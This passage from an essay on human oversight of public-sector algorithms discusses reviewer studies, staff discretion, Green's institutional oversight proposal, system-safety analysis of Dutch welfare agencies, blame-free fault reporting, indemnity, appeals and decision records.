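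Another kind of training aims to develop moral judgement. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (Crafa and Scantamburlo, 2025) describes three pilot sessions with a total of 48 company employees, researchers and students. Participants wrote down concerns about an AI tool and read their recommendations aloud in turn, without comment. The company's staff found the session useful, although some worried about speaking in front of people senior to them. The pilots did not test whether participants oversaw AI systems better afterwards.

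### Three months of checking a study assistant

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a German university statistics course for three months, whereas most studies of reviewers last an hour or two in a laboratory. The course gave its 159 students an AI assistant for discussing exercises. Besides teaching and marking, each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved.

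The researchers sat in on twelve weekly meetings, held workshops after six and twelve weeks, and gave the tutors four questionnaires. The tutors found the workload manageable and felt free to do the task in their own way, though one called the work "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". They also found it repetitive, missed contact with the students, and could not tell whether their comments had any effect.

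In the ninth week, the researchers gave the tutors a new interface that let them choose conversations by length, save them for later, discuss them with other tutors, message students and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also used the tutors' earlier comments to revise the assistant's instructions once, so that it explained less and gave away less in its hints.

The tutors most valued choosing their own conversations and sharing them with colleagues. Seven of the eight reported a greater sense of mastery, and the eighth reported no change. They still doubted that their work made a difference, which was reasonable, since their comments had changed the assistant only once in three months. Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can make up for this lack of influence, so reviewers need to see what happens after they intervene.

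The tutors also contradicted one another, and sometimes themselves. One realised that he had criticised the assistant for opposite things in two conversations. Nobody had decided how much help the assistant should give. An interface can display a standard and show where reviewers disagree about it, but someone in charge has to set it. Otherwise whichever tutor opens the conversation has to decide, and takes the blame if it turns out badly.

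Eight tutors are too few for statistical conclusions, and they used the new interface for only about three weeks. The researchers studied the quality of the work, not how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught. A tutor also risks much less than a claims reviewer when she criticises the software. Still, if people lose interest in a fairly low-pressure reviewing job within weeks, an agency should not assume that benefits staff will stay attentive for years.

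### Discretion without the old favouritism

Giving staff more discretion can bring back the problems that automation was meant to remove. For example, the head of the Dutch student-grants department had plenty of control and used it to refuse a student for arriving by car. Judges in Kentucky used their discretion in ways that widened a racial gap.

An agency can limit this risk by giving staff only as much discretion as each decision needs. A social worker needs freedom to judge whether a home is safe, but a clerk does not need it to count the months between two dates. The agency can also separate the power to stop a decision from the power to replace it. If the Universal Credit caseworker could suspend a refusal while a colleague checked the disputed wage, she could prevent harm without being able to award money to a friend. However, the agency would sometimes pay people who turned out not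 to qualify.

Managers should also compare overrides across groups of applicants and between employees. Green recommends tracking overrides for racial disparities. Managers should check a random sample of accepted results just as closely, or accepting the system's result will become the safer choice for staff.

### Making the agency justify the system first

After the wrongful facial-recognition arrest in Detroit, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said the technology had not failed. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet Green points out that the chief had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but they had not chosen to buy a tool with that error rate.

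Green's alternative, which he calls institutional oversight, makes leaders defend such a choice before anyone uses the system. It applies to high-stakes decisions and has two stages. In the first, the agency writes a report on whether the algorithm is suitable. Some uses are unacceptable however accurate the software is, and Green gives police facial recognition as an example. For other uses, suitability depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness, and outsiders can inspect how it works.

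| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, mostly or entirely alone | People decide, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

If the agency plans to rely on human reviewers, it must also show that they can do the job. Green suggests testing the arrangement in simulated cases, first with members of the public and then with practitioners, and monitoring it after launch. For a yes-or-no system, the tests could estimate whether reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. None of the policies in his survey required such a test before launch.

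In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and must approve it before the agency can go ahead. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has used a similar procedure for surveillance technology since 2018. City departments publish a report, and the council discusses it at a public meeting before voting.

This would change what an inquiry asks after a failure. If an agency had never tested whether staff could catch errors, it could hardly blame them for missing some. Before the programme began, Australia's aged-care department would have had to defend removing the assessors' override. At that point, Taylor Fry's advice to run the system for a period before it affected funding could still have changed the design.

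The evidence for institutional oversight is mostly indirect. Good evidence shows that untested human review often fails, and the trials in Northampton County and Switzerland show that agencies can test a tool on real cases. But Green's full procedure is a proposal, and it could fail in familiar ways. The agency reports on its own system, and a council may lack the expertise to challenge the report. Reviewers may do better in a short test than under a monthly target. Elected politicians also approve bad policies, as Australia's Cabinet did with Robodebt. Once a system is approved, managers could cite the approval in their defence, much as they now cite the human in the loop. Approval would therefore need an expiry date and conditions under which the agency must stop using the system, such as a high rate of successful appeals.

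Delay also does harm. *Better Together?* found larger disparities in the harm children suffered when officials worked without a risk score. An agency that waited years for perfect evidence would leave those disparities in place.

### Tracing an error through the whole organisation

A public report on one algorithm may miss errors that begin elsewhere. System-safety analysis, which engineers developed for fields such as aviation, treats an accident as a failure of control across a whole organisation, including its managers and regulators. Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare*, applied this method to the two national agencies that run much of Dutch social security, using documents and interviews with experts.

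The analysis starts with the losses to be avoided, such as a wrongly calculated benefit or an unjustified investigation. It then identifies the conditions that could lead to them. The Delft researchers named three: flawed logic in an algorithm, flawed information, and citizens who do not understand the algorithm's part in a decision. Next, they mapped who controls each step and what feedback that person receives, from the employee using the software up to the ministry. Finally, they worked out how an action at one point could cause a loss at another. For example, Dutch agencies exchange data automatically through a shared network, so one agency's definition of income can produce a wrong payment at another.

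The map shows why telling staff to use their judgement is not enough. Segeren and colleagues conclude that a useful human check requires knowledge, ability and freedom to act, all of which depend on training, management and the law. They also found conflicting demands at the top of the agencies, which must help citizens while policing fraud, and treat everyone equally while responding to individual needs. If leaders do not settle these conflicts, employees have to do so case by case.

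A full analysis would end with safety constraints, which are rules the system must never break. Segeren and colleagues left these out because their subject was too broad. For Universal Credit, one constraint might be that a wage figure the claimant disputes cannot reduce her award until someone has checked it with the employer. The agency would then have to decide who checks the figure and which manager is responsible for the check.

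Without such assignments, a map of everyone's contribution could recreate the problem of many hands, because each manager could point to the other people on it. The researchers acknowledge that their choice of what to include was partly subjective. Segeren also interned at the Dutch data protection authority, which supervises algorithms, and later joined its staff.

### Reporting faults without automatic punishment

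In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood an instruction for the approach to the airport. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning pilots at other airlines.

NASA has run such a reporting system since 1976. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally escapes a fine or a suspended licence, although the regulator can still record the violation. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or pilots with another recent violation. NASA removes names before it shares the reports, and it has no power to punish anyone.

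A similar system could have helped Colleen Taylor, whose warnings about Robodebt went to the department running it. An outside body could have compared her warnings with reports from other offices and published the pattern without naming her.

However, copying aviation's rules exactly would not work. Pilots mostly report near misses, and the protection excludes accidents. In a benefits office, a wrong refusal has often already done harm by the time anyone notices it, so the same exclusion would leave staff unprotected in the cases that matter most. A caseworker may also be reporting a fault in her employer's system rather than her own mistake, and an employer can retaliate through a poor appraisal without mentioning the report. Voluntary reports also cannot measure how common a fault is, because some offices will report more than others.

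Protection from punishment should not extend to deliberate wrongdoing. European aviation law uses the term "just culture" for an arrangement in which staff are not punished for conduct in keeping with their training and experience, but can still be punished for gross negligence and wilful violations.

### Indemnity and the incentive to take care

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone's losses or legal costs. California already requires employers to indemnify employees for losses that result from obeying instructions, even unlawful ones, unless the employee believed at the time that the instructions were unlawful. An employer that pays for the consequences of its instructions has more reason to give sound ones. But an indemnity does not protect an employee's job or professional licence, and dismissal was the greater threat to naviHealth's case managers.

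A badly designed indemnity could also make review worse. In the earlier example based on mock jurors, an employee who wanted to protect herself would accept a result until she was about 59% sure it was wrong. If her employer covered her only when she followed the system, accepting would carry no risk, while overriding would carry a risk of $73(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that the system is wrong. Accepting would then be safer for her even if she were 99% sure the result was wrong.

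Covering mistaken overrides as well would remove that bias. But unconditional cover would protect an employee who never opened the file as much as one who read it carefully, and skipping the file would save time. Green argues that accountability should depend on whether the agency should have been using the algorithm and whether people could reasonably be expected to oversee it. He does not propose complete immunity.

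An indemnity could cover employees who made the checks their time and access allowed and reported any serious doubts, whatever they decided. It would protect the Universal Credit caseworker who passed on a disputed wage figure, but would not fully protect a Cigna doctor who signed denials in batches without opening the files.

### When applicants contest a decision

Applicants often have evidence that neither the system nor the reviewer has seen, such as a payslip, so contesting a decision can correct errors that even careful review would miss. But Segeren and colleagues warn that people who do not know an algorithm was involved will struggle to find the source of a mistake, and the applicants whom Karusala and colleagues interviewed often needed expert help.

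Offices also need enough staff to handle extra appeals. Suppose an office refuses 1,000 applicants a month, 18% of those applicants appeal, and each appeal takes half an hour, for a total of 90 hours. If clearer letters raised the share to 50%, appeals would take 250 hours. The additional 160 hours is roughly a full-time employee's month. If managers don't add staff, employees will have less time for first reviews and will make more errors, which will lead to more appeals.

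Appeals can reduce the burden on staff if the office learns from them. When several applicants prove that the same database is out of date, a manager could reopen every similar refusal, so that caseworkers do not have to handle the same complaint hundreds of times. Holding appeals against employees, as naviHealth did, gives staff a reason to discourage them, so managers would also have to stop doing that.

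### A record of one decision

All these proposals depend on knowing what an employee saw and could do. A short record could capture this while the case is fresh. Here is an invented one for the Universal Credit claimant whose employer reported the wrong wage:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System output | Award reduced to zero because of a reported wage of £2,400 |
| Evidence seen | Wage report; claimant's bank statement, which shows no wage; employer's payroll not available |
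| Time spent | 7 minutes (office target: 5) |
| Power to change | None over the wage or the award; can refer the case to the data team |
| Action | Referred the wage to the data team; told the claimant how to dispute it |
| Reason | The bank statement conflicts with the wage report |

If the claimant later loses her home, this record shows that the caseworker noticed the error, had no power to correct it and reported it to someone who might be able to. An inquiry would next examine the data team and whoever decided that a disputed wage should take effect immediately. Two hundred similar records would be strong evidence of a fault in the system.

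The same record could harm the caseworker. It proves that she doubted the wage, so a hostile manager could ask why she did not phone the employer. It also shows that she missed her time target. And if staff had to fill in the "power to change" line themselves, their own employer could supply standard wording claiming that staff had full discretion. The Post Office similarly used postmasters' signed accounts against them.

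The software could fill in the output, the time and the employee's actual permissions in each record, leaving her to write only the evidence, action and reason. After leaving the job, she could keep access to a copy with the claimant's personal details removed. The employer could agree not to use the recorded times to discipline individuals for slowness. Two minutes of writing for each of 1,000 cases adds up to about 33 hours, so staff could complete full records only for overrides, disputed cases and a random sample of the rest.

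The record should also show who received the caseworker's referral, when they replied and what they did. Otherwise it will show that she knew about the error but not whether her managers acted on it.
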